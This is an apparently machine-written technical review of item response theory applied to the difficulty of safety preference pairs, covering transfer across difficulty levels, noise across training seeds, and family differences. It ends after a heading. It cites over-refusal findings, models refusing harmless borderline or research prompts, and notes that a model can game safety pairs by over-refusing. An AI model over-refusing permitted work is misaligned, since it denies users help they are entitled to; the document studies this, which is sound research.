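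A curriculum assumes that easy examples prepare a model for harder ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested how far training at one difficulty level helps at another. They used the answers of thousands of language models, already recorded on a public leaderboard, to fit Rasch models to six datasets of science, mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge questions. Between 4,354 and 5,870 language models had answered each dataset. The estimated difficulties also held for the newer Qwen3 models, whose answers weren't used in the fitting. Their accuracy fell steadily from the easiest questions to the hardest.

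Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten equal bands by difficulty. They fine-tuned a model on one band for five epochs and compared its accuracy on the other nine before and after fine-tuning. They repeated this for every band and for seven Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Training on one difficulty band helped most on neighbouring bands and less on more distant ones. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, a 14B Qwen model trained on the easiest band did well on the next few bands but poorly from about the middle of the range upwards. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bands made the model worse at easy questions than it was without fine-tuning. On ARC, a set of school science questions, there was almost no transfer from easy to hard or from hard to easy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the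 Qwen models transferred moderately well, but the Llama models mostly didn't.

Earlier studies had reported much better transfer, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy. Kordi and colleagues suggest this is because many of those studies used human ratings of difficulty and only two or three levels. Human measures matched IRT difficulty poorly. The number of reasoning steps correlated with IRT difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but at −0.08 on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems.

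Small training sets may account for some of the poor transfer. A tenth of ARC is only 117 questions, and training on so few for five epochs could damage a model whatever their difficulty. Wrong answer keys may also contribute. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (Cui, Debelak and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 5,000 language models on GSM8K. About 1% of the test questions had a reference answer that conflicted with the correct solution, and these were on average 3.7 units harder than the rest. That is only a handful of questions, but if the share is the same across the whole dataset and all such questions fall in the hardest band, about a tenth of that band has wrong answers.

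All six datasets measure capabilities, and the training was ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, not DPO. Refusal may well transfer more widely, because a model can pass safety pairs at every level of difficulty by over-refusing.

### A response table for safety pairs

No published study appears to have fitted an IRT model to the safety pairs in a training set. Fonseca Rivera et al. and Spagliardi et al. worked with benchmark prompts. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* applies IRT within training, but its items are the criteria in a grading rubric and its respondents are one model's sampled answers. The design below is therefore a proposal that combines parts of existing work.

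The rows of the table are models and the columns are pairs. The main decision is what a 1 in a cell should mean.

In a ranking table, a 1 means that the model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. *RewardBench* marks reward models this way, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) explains. Ability here means how well a model recognises the answer the dataset prefers. A pair is hard when its two answers are difficult to tell apart or its label is wrong.

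In a refusal table, a 1 means that the model refuses when it writes its own response to the prompt. The ability measured is then how strictly a model refuses, and a pair is hard when models tend to comply with the request. The table does not use the two answers in the pair, so all pairs that share a prompt get the same difficulty.

For a ranking table, the developer also has to decide how models score the answers. Total log-probability would be a bad choice, because every extra token lowers it and a short refusal would usually beat a long set of instructions. Implicit reward margins only partly avoid this problem, and they require a suitable reference model for every respondent. Reward models score answers directly, but they can show only which answers are hard to judge.

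A three-parameter item response model with a floor of 0.5 may not fit training pairs, even though guessing would rank half of them correctly. A language model trained mainly to be helpful may prefer the unsafe answer in nearly every pair, and so score far below that floor.

Another option is to give each answer its own column. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) treats each combination of a question and a plan for solving it as an item, and counts the plan that makes the question easier as more helpful. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) fits a Rasch model with language models as the graders and the answers as the items. For a safety pair, each model could classify both answers as safe or unsafe. The results would show whether a pair is hard because the refusal looks unsafe or because the rejected answer looks harmless.

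A model may have memorised the labels of pairs it trained on, so both ranking tables and tables of classified answers should exclude its responses to those pairs. A developer could train each model on a random half of the data and have it score the other half, as Gao and colleagues do for validation loss. This leaves half of the cells empty, but an IRT fit, unlike a simple count, can allow for that.

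The respondents also need to vary. If all of them refuse a request, the table can't show how easy it is. Lalor and colleagues' method of corrupting some labels would work here too, but with safety pairs it means training models to prefer harmful answers, and a developer would have to keep those models secure. The respondents should also come from more than one base model.

### Six models and five pairs

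Here is an invented ranking table for five pairs:

- **Alarm**: the user asks how to disable his neighbour's burglar alarm.
- **Lock**: the original pair, with a refusal and lock-picking instructions.
- **Plants**: the user says he has permission but no key, and the chosen answer is still a refusal.
- **Translated**: the lock pair in a language that most of the models barely know.
- **Tool**: the lock request again, but the rejected answer is a polite refusal that reveals which tool would do the job.

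| Model | Alarm | Lock | Plants | Translated | Tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Models correct | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |

With so few models, the Rasch model is the only sensible choice. A full fit would estimate all the difficulties together, but with a complete table we can get close by treating each column separately. Assuming again that abilities follow the standard normal distribution $\phi$, we look for the difficulty $b_j$ at which the expected share of correct models equals the observed share $p_j$:

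$$p_j = \int \sigma(\theta - b_j)\,\phi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Four of the six models rank the lock pair correctly. If all six had an ability of 0, the pair's difficulty would be the log-odds of failure, $\log(2/4)$, or −0.69. Because abilities vary, the pass rate changes more slowly with difficulty, so the pair's difficulty is further from zero, at about −0.8. For the tool pair, the difficulty would be $\log(5/1)$, or 1.61, if all abilities were 0, and is about 1.9 when they vary.

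Now suppose we also sample an answer from each model and record whether it refuses. The two tables give these difficulties:

| Pair | Models that rank it correctly | Ranking difficulty | Models that refuse | Refusal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 5 | −1.9 | 5 | −1.9 |
| Lock | 4 | −0.8 | 3 | 0 |
| Plants | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Translated | 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Tool | 1 | 1.9 | 3 | 0 |

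The tool pair is the hardest to rank, but it is only as hard to refuse as the lock pair because both contain the same request. The plants pair is of average difficulty to rank and the hardest to refuse. A developer who wants the model to recognise subtle leaks would look for pairs like the tool pair. One who wants to find requests the model doesn't refuse would use the refusal column, but would have to check whether the model should refuse each one.

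These estimates are very rough. With six models, the standard error of a difficulty estimate near the middle of the scale is about 1, so even the order of the lock and plants pairs could easily be due to chance. With 60 independent models, the standard error would be about 0.3.

### What 10,000 pairs would cost

A complete table for 10,000 pairs and 60 models has 600,000 cells.

To fill a ranking table, each model reads both answers but doesn't write anything. If the answers are as long as those to harmful prompts in *Tucano 2 Cool* and the prompt takes 50 tokens, each cell takes about 945 tokens and the whole table takes 567 million. An 8B model needs roughly 16 billion operations per token, so a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish in a little over six hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that costs about $20. Implicit margins need a second pass through a reference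 model, which doubles the computation if every respondent has its own reference.

If the developer also has to train the crowd, they could train each of the 60 models with DPO for one epoch on half of the pairs and then use it to score the other half. By the same arithmetic, training takes about 13 hours and scoring about three. Each pair would then have about 30 responses instead of 60. Loading models and idle time would add to these figures, but the amount of computing is modest.

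A refusal table costs more because the models have to write 600,000 answers, or 240 million tokens at an average of 400 tokens each. A judge then has to read every answer along with the request and its own instructions, which adds perhaps another 420 million tokens. At an assumed average of $1 per million tokens, the total is about $660. Sampling ten answers per prompt, which would give each model's rate of harmful answers, raises the total to about $6,600. This scale is realistic, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set out to collect about a million answers (192 models and 5,255 prompts), each of up to 1,024 tokens.

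The cost grows in proportion to the number of pairs, so a million pairs would cost a hundred times as much as 10,000. Each new pair also needs responses from the whole crowd before its difficulty can be estimated.

### Predicting difficulty from the text

A developer could avoid most of that cost by measuring the difficulty of some pairs and predicting the rest from their wording. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, call this amortized calibration. They convert each question into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers from inside Llama-3-8B, and replace the separate difficulty of every question with a function of that list. In the linear version they tested,

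$$b_j = w^\top e_j + c$$

where $e_j$ is the embedding, and $w$ and $c$ are the same for all questions. Fitting the model means finding the $w$ and $c$ that make the recorded answers most probable. A new question then needs only an embedding, not answers from dozens of models.

Truong and colleagues applied this to 22 datasets, including the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, with 217,268 questions and answers from 172 language models. The predicted difficulties explained the models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated in the usual way, on both the training questions and the held-out ones. They fitted one predictor per dataset and a joint predictor for all the datasets. The joint predictor is less relevant to training data because it can do well partly by learning which datasets are hard, whereas a developer wants to rank the pairs within one dataset.

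In *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, Shang, Tang and He (2026) later used 11 of the same datasets to test how well a richer model, with several abilities, could rank unseen questions by how likely a given language model was to answer them correctly. The AUROC was high for new questions from the dataset used for fitting, but much closer to 0.5, the score for guessing, for questions from other datasets. Results for a typical language model were probably worse, because the reported figures are the 90th percentile across language models. A predictor fitted to blunt harmful requests may therefore be of little use for requests inside a role-play, and a developer would need to measure some pairs of each kind.

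The predictor needs only the prompt for a refusal table, but for a ranking table it also needs both answers. It will learn whatever makes pairs look hard in the ranking table, so if implicit margins make pairs with long rejected answers look hard, it will probably learn to measure length.

Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write new questions at a chosen difficulty, which could in principle fill gaps in a training set. The predicted difficulty of its questions was close to the target, with an average error of about 0.15 on new targets, but they had used the same predictor to train the generator. When they gave generated AIR-Bench questions to 35 models, they mainly checked that the models' estimated abilities stayed about the same, which is weaker evidence that each question was as hard as intended.

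Cui and colleagues use a language model to explain why items are hard, which embeddings don't do. They give the model groups of easy and hard questions, and it proposes reasons in plain English for the difference. A second model marks which questions fit each reason, and the researchers keep the reasons that best predict difficulty in a regression on held-out questions. On GSM8K, problems in which one intermediate result feeds into the next were about 1.5 units harder than the others. The reasons predicted the difficulty of unseen questions about as well as opaque methods, or better. When the researchers edited questions to fit a reason, the measured difficulty moved in the expected direction. The reasons worked less well on WinoGrande, the fill-in-the-blank dataset that Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped, where most effects were small.

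A safety pair might be difficult because the user claims to have permission, or because the rejected answer is itself a refusal. A developer could read a list of these reasons and decide which kinds of difficulty the model should learn from. The list might also reveal bad labels, as it did on GSM8K.

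## Do difficulty estimates hold across training runs and model families?

A developer who has collected a response table, or trained a predictor on one, will want to reuse the difficulty estimates for the next model. This works only if the estimates stay much the same when circumstances change, and there are three main reasons they might not.

Estimates of an example's difficulty can vary for three reasons. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, which is called sampling noise. Retraining the model with the data in a different random order produces a slightly different model, which adds seed noise. Estimates can also change when they come from a model of another size or family.

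Sampling noise affects some difficulty measures more than others. It is large for a harmful rate based on eight sampled answers. A loss or a margin has almost no sampling noise, because a fixed model gives a fixed answer the same log-probability every time.

### Splitting a score into its parts

Suppose we score the same pairs with several models and train each model several times. We can write the difficulty of pair $j$ for model $m$ in run $s$ as

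$$d_{jms} = \mu + P_j + M_m + I_{jm} + e_{jms}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $P_j$ is how much harder pair $j$ is than average for all models, and $M_m$ is how much higher model $m$ scores on every pair. The interaction $I_{jm}$ is the extra difficulty of pair $j$ for model $m$ in particular. The remainder $e_{jms}$ is seed noise plus any sampling noise, and scoring the same trained model twice separates the two.

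Here are invented validation losses for three of the earlier pairs, with two runs of each model. Model 2 appears twice, to show two ways things might turn out:

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2, first case | Model 2, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.3 | 1.1, 0.9 |
| Plants | 1.0, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Locked out | 1.3, 1.5 | 1.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.3 |

In the first case, the overall average is 0.8 and the lock pair averages 0.4, so its pair effect is −0.4. Model 1 averages 0.9, so its model effect is +0.1. Together these predict 0.5 for model 1 on the lock pair. Its actual average is 0.4, which leaves an interaction of −0.1, and the two runs are 0.1 either side of that. If we do the same for every cell, square the effects and add them up, we get these shares of the total variation:

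| | Pair | Model | Interaction | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 80% | 7.5% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Second case | 5% | 7.5% | 80% | 7.5% |

Model 1's scores are the same in both cases. Someone who had only trained model 1 would see a repeatable ranking but couldn't tell, even after another fifty training runs, whether it would be useful for model 2 or almost exactly backwards.

Let $\sigma_P^2$, $\sigma_I^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ be the variances of the pair effects, the interactions and the noise. If we average each model's scores over $n$ runs, the expected correlation between two such averages is

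$$\frac{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_I^2+\sigma_e^2/n} \;\text{ (same model)} \qquad \frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_I^2+\sigma_e^2/n} \;\text{ (different models)}$$

The model effect does not affect the correlations because it shifts every pair by the same amount. With variances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, single runs correlate at 0.80 for the same model and 0.60 for different models. Averaging five runs raises these correlations to 0.95 and 0.71. With unlimited runs, the same-model correlation reaches 1, but the different-model correlation reaches only 0.75.

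### How much of the disagreement is sampling noise?

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems has a similar labelling issue. Developers sample several answers to each problem, count how many are right, and label problems with low success rates as hard. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, checked how well such labels repeat by training a small Qwen model on 1,023 problems with five seeds. They called a problem difficult if the model solved it at most 10% of the time.

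The researchers compared sets of difficult problems using Jaccard similarity, the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either. With 32 answers per problem, models trained with different seeds had a similarity of 0.751, while two rounds of sampling from the same trained model had a similarity of 0.798. Sampling alone therefore produced a disagreement of 0.202, about 81% of the 0.249 between seeds. With 128 answers per problem, the share was about 74%, though this figure comes from a single pair of seeds.

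Most unstable labels belong to problems close to the threshold. For example, a developer might call a request hard if at least half of a model's sampled answers are harmful. If the model's true harmful rate for a request is 40%, the label should be "not hard", but it will be wrong about 41% of the time with 8 answers, 17% with 32 and 1% with 128.

Chakma and colleagues turned this into a way to choose the number of answers in advance. They estimated how the true success rates were distributed and calculated how similar two independently labelled sets would be:

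| Answers per problem | Predicted similarity |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.81 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

The last two rows, for 40 and 64 answers, are extrapolations. The researchers fixed these predictions (0.813 and 0.840) before collecting any new answers, and then measured 0.845 and 0.874. The method seems sound, but the numbers are specific to one model, dataset and threshold. If a safety-trained model refuses nearly every request nearly every time, few requests will have refusal rates close to a threshold of one half, and far fewer answers would be enough.

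The way a developer combines runs can affect which problems count as difficult more than the seed does. Chakma and colleagues started with 292 candidate problems. Based on a single run, between 145 and 150 of them counted as difficult but sometimes solved, depending on the run. A rule from an earlier study, which drops a problem if any one run never solved it in training, left 74 when applied to all five runs. Dropping only the problems that no run solved left 228. Pooling the raw answers and applying the threshold once is better. Two sets based on 128 pooled answers had a similarity of 0.877, compared with 0.791 when a problem had to count as difficult in each of four batches of 32.

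The label "never solved" was also unreliable. Of 218 problems that earned no reward during training, a model solved 116 at least once when given 128 more attempts. The same could easily happen with refusals. If a model refuses a request 5% of the time, eight sampled answers will contain no refusal about two-thirds of the time. The recipe in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* discards prompts with no safe answer among the samples, so it would discard some prompts that the model sometimes refuses, purely by chance.

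Unstable labels did not clearly harm training. Two versions of the rule removed 5.0% and 27.6% of the usable training signal, but the resulting models differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy. The experiment was too small to show that the two versions were equivalent.

Repeated sampling also helps identify real interactions between models and prompts. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, fitted Rasch models to nine language models' responses to harmful requests and other prompts, with 40 responses per model and prompt. If a Rasch model predicts that a language model will refuse a request half of the time, a single refusal can't show whether the prediction is wrong. But 34 refusals in 40 responses would be more than four standard errors above the prediction, so something about that combination of model and request would be unusual.

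Those standard errors assume that each answer is an independent draw with a fixed probability. Buran and Čadek find in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than this assumption implies, especially when models work as agents. Providers may also change the model behind an API, so a difficulty estimate from one version may not hold for the next. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried one API model twice, two months apart, and its scores changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with the 2.0% they expected from resampling.

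### What changes when the same model trains again

The most careful study of seed noise used images. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024), Kwok, Anand and colleagues trained a small image classifier 40 times on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories. In each run, they scored every image's difficulty in several ways, including average loss, the number of forgetting events and the epoch at which the network learned the image for good.

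Scores from single runs were noisy, and most varied more for harder pictures. Averages over five runs were still very uncertain. Between two such averages, the typical picture moved 1,500 to 5,000 places in the ranking, or 3–10% of the dataset, depending on the score. The 95% range of the moves extended to between 10% and 40% of the dataset. When the pictures were split into an easier and a harder half, 5–20% of them changed halves between one set of five runs and the other.

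These shifts can occur even when correlations are high. If scores follow a normal distribution and two sets of scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of examples that cross the median is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. At a correlation of 0.95, this share is 10%. Selective DPO, which keeps the easier half of the pairs, would therefore replace a tenth of its selection on a second attempt. A method that keeps only the hardest tenth, like the one Qi and colleagues use, would replace about a fifth of its selection.

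When averaged over runs, the different scores mostly agreed. Every pair had a rank correlation above 0.6, and most were much higher. A principal component analysis found that one component, with nearly equal weight on every score, accounted for about 85% of the variation, and Kwok and colleagues interpret it as a common notion of difficulty. But using that component as the score didn't make rankings more repeatable, so combining several scores from one run doesn't remove the need for more runs.

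The 85% describes agreement between scores for the same network, so it doesn't show that difficulty carries over to another one. The agreement is also unsurprising, because most of the scores come from the network's own outputs or gradients and the same labels. A harmful rate or disagreement among annotators could easily be a separate component.

Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet and VGG networks of different widths and depths, 20 times each, and tested whether each picture's average difficulty differed between networks. It did for many pictures, and the researchers conclude that only a minority have scores that don't depend on the model. Switching architecture generally changed scores more than making a ResNet deeper, and the gap in size between two networks explained little of the difference. The scores of eight model-sensitive pictures were enough to tell a ResNet from a VGG, perfectly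 for most types of score. The picture-by-picture tests were for statistical significance, so they show that the differences exist but not that they are large.

*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020), an earlier study, had more reassuring results. It recorded the epoch at which each CIFAR-10 picture was learned under 142 combinations of architecture and training method. The order was very similar among convolutional networks (the type that includes ResNet and VGG) but less similar between those and simpler, fully connected networks. Six difficulty scores from a ResNet and a VGG, based on loss, learning time and held-out accuracy, all correlated highly. The ranking of a whole dataset can therefore be broadly stable even though many individual pictures change position.

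Wu and colleagues also found two exceptions to this agreement. After 180 epochs, the ResNet's training loss no longer correlated with the other scores, probably because the network had memorised the pictures. When they trained a network on the hardest pictures first, the order in which it learned the pictures changed considerably. So a difficulty score can depend on the training schedule as well as on the model.

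It is unclear how much of this applies to preference pairs. These image networks started from random weights, while DPO starts from a model that has already had nearly all its training, so two DPO runs have much more in common. Gao and colleagues found a consistent order of learning across 40 DPO runs, which suggests that seeds matter less in DPO. Nobody seems to have published rank shifts for safety pairs, though measuring them would take only a few extra training runs.

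### Using another model's data map

Scores from one model can be useful for training another even if the two models would rank the examples differently. Besides the partial success with a 3B model's ordering for a 7B model, the best evidence comes from data maps. Du, Gatt and Nguyen (*FTFT*, 2023) built maps with a range of older language models, used each map to pick the most ambiguous third of a dataset, and then trained a larger model, DeBERTaV3-Large, on that third.

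One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They tested the trained models on ordinary examples and on three rounds of adversarial ones, which people had written to fool such models. The accuracies were:

| Model behind the map | Ordinary | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all the data) | 91.2 | 59.9 | 45.1 | 42.1 |
| DeBERTaV3-Large itself | 90.9 | 59.0 | 46.1 | 41.9 |
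| DeBERTaV3-Small | 90.8 | 60.1 | 46.2 | 41.5 |
| BERT-Large | 89.4 | 62.0 | 48.6 | 44.7 |
| ELECTRA-Small | 90.8 | 50.7 | 39.9 | 37.1 |
| TinyBERT | 89.3 | 42.5 | 34.4 | 33.6 |

A map from a smaller DeBERTa worked as well as the model's own map. Maps from different sizes of DeBERTa shared nearly as many ambiguous examples as maps from different seeds of the same size. The map from BERT-Large, a model from another family, gave the best adversarial results.

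The two weakest models produced bad maps. Du and colleagues explain that a capable model learns the easy examples almost at once and the difficult ones gradually, so the difficult ones have high variability. A weak model never learns the difficult ones, and its probabilities for the easy ones rise slowly, so the easy ones get labeled "ambiguous" instead. When they repeated the experiment with a different large model, the same two maps failed, so the problem was the weakness of the scoring model and not a mismatch between families.

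The first column shows a risk of scoring safety pairs with a small model. Training on the examples ELECTRA-Small chose barely lowered scores on ordinary examples but lowered them by about nine points in the first adversarial round. A safety team that tested the final model only on blunt harmful requests might miss similar damage until someone tried a jailbreak.

### Fitting each family separately

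Psychometrics has a standard test for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when an item is harder for one group of respondents than for another group of equal ability. A researcher could test for DIF in safety data by fitting an IRT model separately to each model family's responses, putting the estimates on a common scale, and checking which prompts still differ in difficulty.

The middle step is necessary because each fit has its own zero, so if the Qwen models are less strict on average, every prompt will look harder in their fit. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to hold the parameters of anchor items constant between fits.

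*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links its fits for different parts of the benchmark through the language models, since every model answers every part. Fits for different model families, such as Llama and Qwen, have no models in common, so they have to be linked through shared prompts.

Here are invented Rasch difficulties for three anchor prompts and the plants request:

| Prompt | Llama fit | Qwen fit | Qwen fit after linking |
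|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Anchor 2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Anchor 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Plants | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The anchors are on average 0.6 higher in the Qwen fit, so we subtract 0.6 from every Qwen difficulty. (In a 2PL fit the unit can differ too, so we would also rescale the difficulties so that the anchors had the same spread in both fits.) After linking, the anchors nearly match, but the plants request is still 1.2 units harder for the Qwen models. At an ability of 0.5 on the common scale, a Llama model refuses the plants request with probability 0.57 and a Qwen model with probability 0.29.

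A gap of 1.2 could arise by chance. With 30 independent models in each family, the standard error would be about 0.4 for each difficulty and about 0.6 for the gap, so this gap is two standard errors. If there were no real differences between the families, around 500 of 10,000 prompts would still have gaps that large. Assuming 30 independent models per family is also optimistic. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 36 came from Alibaba's Qwen team, and no other developer supplied more than 19.

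If the anchor items are harder for one model family, linking hides that difference and creates false differences in other items. Researchers often start with all items as anchors, remove those that appear to have DIF, and refit. This works when a minority of items differ, but not when a family is more lenient on nearly every prompt, because the data then look the same as if the family had lower ability.

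Wang and colleagues justify using the Rasch model partly by arguing that its difficulties are comparable between suitable panels of models, up to a constant shift. This comparability is a property of the Rasch model, so it holds for real prompts only to the extent that the Rasch model fits them. A test for differential item functioning (DIF) checks this fit.

### Why a random half-split doesn't test this

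In the split-half checks on IRT estimates, both halves contained roughly the same mix of families, so their estimates could agree even if difficulty differed between families. Suppose a table has 40 Llama models and 40 Qwen models, and the plants request has a difficulty of 0.2 for one family and 1.4 for the other. A random half would have about 20 models from each family, so both halves would give an estimate near 0.8. The two estimates would agree almost perfectly, but both would be wrong by about 0.6 for every model.

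A random split measures how much noise is left in the average over this set of models. The interaction with family is present in both halves, so it doesn't show up as disagreement between them. Measuring it requires splitting the models by family, for example by estimating the difficulties without any Qwen models and checking how well they predict the Qwen models' answers.

One result from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggests that safety data may contain sizeable interactions. They found 41 pairs of models whose abilities a 40-item test couldn't distinguish on any of the eight benchmarks, yet the two models in a pair got different scores on a median of 1,052 prompts, about a fifth of the total. Some of that is noise, and IRT predicts that two models of equal ability will often differ on prompts near their level. But 24 of the 41 pairs were versions or sizes from the same developer, so models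 from the same family can disagree too.

### Tests between families of language models

The most thorough test for DIF between families covers capabilities, not safety. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, compared Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi models on five benchmarks. They fitted all the families together and gave each combination of item and family its own term:

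$$P(x_{im}=1) = \sigma\big(\eta_{im} + b_i + \delta_{i,f(m)}\big)$$

Here $b_i$ is how easy item $i$ is, $\delta_{i,f(m)}$ is the extra advantage that model $m$'s family has on it, and $\eta_{im}$ adjusts for the model's abilities. They allowed for between 8 and 128 abilities, depending on the benchmark, because otherwise a family that was good at algebra in general would appear to have DIF on every algebra question.

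The researchers split the models by owner (the person or organisation that had uploaded them) rather than at random, so that one owner's near-copies couldn't end up in both halves. Both halves still contained every family, so the split tested whether family differences repeat, and to some extent they did. The estimated family effects had median correlations of 0.31 to 0.59 between halves. Of the fifth of items with the most differential item functioning (DIF) in one half, 32–39% were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. This suggests that families do differ in which items are hard for them, but a list of the affected items is still unreliable.

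The differences were large enough to change close comparisons. Zheng and Yang ranked the models again using only the half of the items with the least differential item functioning (DIF). The overall rankings hardly changed. But among pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other, 31–47% swapped places on four of the benchmarks, compared with 11–25% using a random half of the items. On WinoGrande, the low-DIF half caused no more swaps than a random half. No family gained on every benchmark.

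They couldn't explain what the affected items had in common. Two AI annotators compared 250 high-DIF items with matched controls on ten yes-or-no features, and none reliably distinguished the two groups. In exams for people, DIF sometimes has a mundane cause. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, analysed 42,180 school test items and found that many words associated with DIF came from minor topics that the test was meant to cover. DIF in a safety prompt might likewise reflect a topic that one developer treats more strictly, rather than a fault in the prompt.

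Interactions between models and items can also arise within a family. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, fitted a statistical model that gives each language model and each item a position on a map. The further a language model is from an item, the less likely it is to answer correctly, after allowing for its overall ability and the item's difficulty. The method doesn't require models to be labelled by family in advance.

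Two of the 1,348 models are versions of Mistral 7B that differ in the preference-training method. Their total scores on 5,761 reasoning questions differed by only 17. But on one task, one version was about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C. Preference training had apparently given them different biases toward answer letters. A ranking table for safety pairs could have the same problem if models chose between answers labelled A and B, so a developer should at least swap the order of the answers and average the results.

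*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* applied the DIF test to translations of the same question. After linking, translated mathematics problems differed in difficulty from their English versions by 1.14 units on average. Among the items flagged as having DIF in the study's two benchmarks, the shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points. Zheng and Yang's estimates are on a different scale, so they can't be compared directly with these results.

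### Why families might disagree about safety pairs

No published study appears to have tested whether difficulty estimates hold across model families for safety pairs, or even for harmful requests. There are reasons to expect difficulty to depend more on the model family there than in mathematics, where every developer wants the same answer.

Developers have different refusal policies. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts at several levels of risk, and the gap between providers was widest on the harmless prompts. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests, while GLM-5 refused at most 8.9% of prompts at any risk level.

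A strict policy doesn't necessarily change which prompts are hard, though. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of harmless borderline questions. If they are equally strict on every topic, their strictness is a model effect and the order of difficulty stays the same. The order changes if one family is stricter about biology than burglary and another is stricter about burglary. *RefusalBench* covers only biology, so it can't show whether strictness varies by topic.

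Prior safety training could have a stronger effect, and it can push two measures of difficulty in opposite directions. Suppose a model that has already learned to refuse the lock request gives the refusal a log-probability of −5 and the instructions −90. By harmful rate, the pair is very easy. But DPO can raise the refusal's log-probability by at most 5, while a model with no safety training might start at −45 for the refusal and −55 for the instructions, which leaves much more room to raise it. The second model could well reach a given margin sooner, so by that measure the pair would look easier for the less safe model.

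Model families also change over time. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on a fixed set of trustworthiness benchmarks. Scores moved between generations by well over the amount expected if nothing had changed. These are overall scores, which could shift without changing how the prompts rank by difficulty, but the shift is still a reason to check old difficulty estimates on a new generation before relying on them.

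Shared distillation data makes separately developed model families more alike. If two developers train on refusals written by the same large model, the same pairs may be hard for both developers' models because of that shared source. A test between those two families would then find little differential item functioning (DIF), but the difficulty estimates could still be wrong for a third family trained on a different model's refusals.

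It can also be unclear what family a model belongs to. The table that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used includes deepseek-r1-distill-llama-70b, which DeepSeek made by training one of Meta's Llama models on answers from DeepSeek's R1. It might behave like R1 on mathematics, but whether it refuses like a Llama model would have to be tested, and a developer who groups models by company would be guessing. It would be safer to run the test several times, grouping the models by developer, by base model and, where known, by teacher, to see which grouping produces the most DIF.

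## Does choosing or ordering pairs by difficulty make models safer?

A difficulty score that doesn't carry over between model families can still help a developer who recomputes it for each model. Two studies of safety training do this, and both report safer models. Kumar and colleagues train on the easy pairs first and the hard ones last. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, train only on the hardest half of their prompts.

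### Scoring a pair against the model's own answer

Kumar and colleagues order the pairs by their similarity score, which compares the untrained model's own answer $\hat y$ with the pair's safe and unsafe answers. If $e$ is the encoder's vector for an answer, the score is

$$q = \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y_c}) - \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y_r})$$

A high $q$ marks an easy pair. The encoder reads only the first 256 tokens of each answer.

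The models were versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B without their built-in refusals. Before training, they gave harmful answers to 73–94% of the prompts in three safety benchmarks. If they complied about as often with the training prompts, $q$ can't depend mainly on whether they refuse a request. It may depend more on the wording of the safe answer.

Suppose the model answers the lock request with instructions that have a similarity of 0.8 to the rejected answer. A refusal that mentions the front door and suggests a locksmith might have a similarity of 0.6 to those instructions because it shares their topic, giving a score of −0.2. A bare "I can't help with that" might have a similarity of only 0.1, giving −0.7. The second pair would count as much harder, although the request and the model's behaviour are the same in both.

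### Three stages from easy to hard

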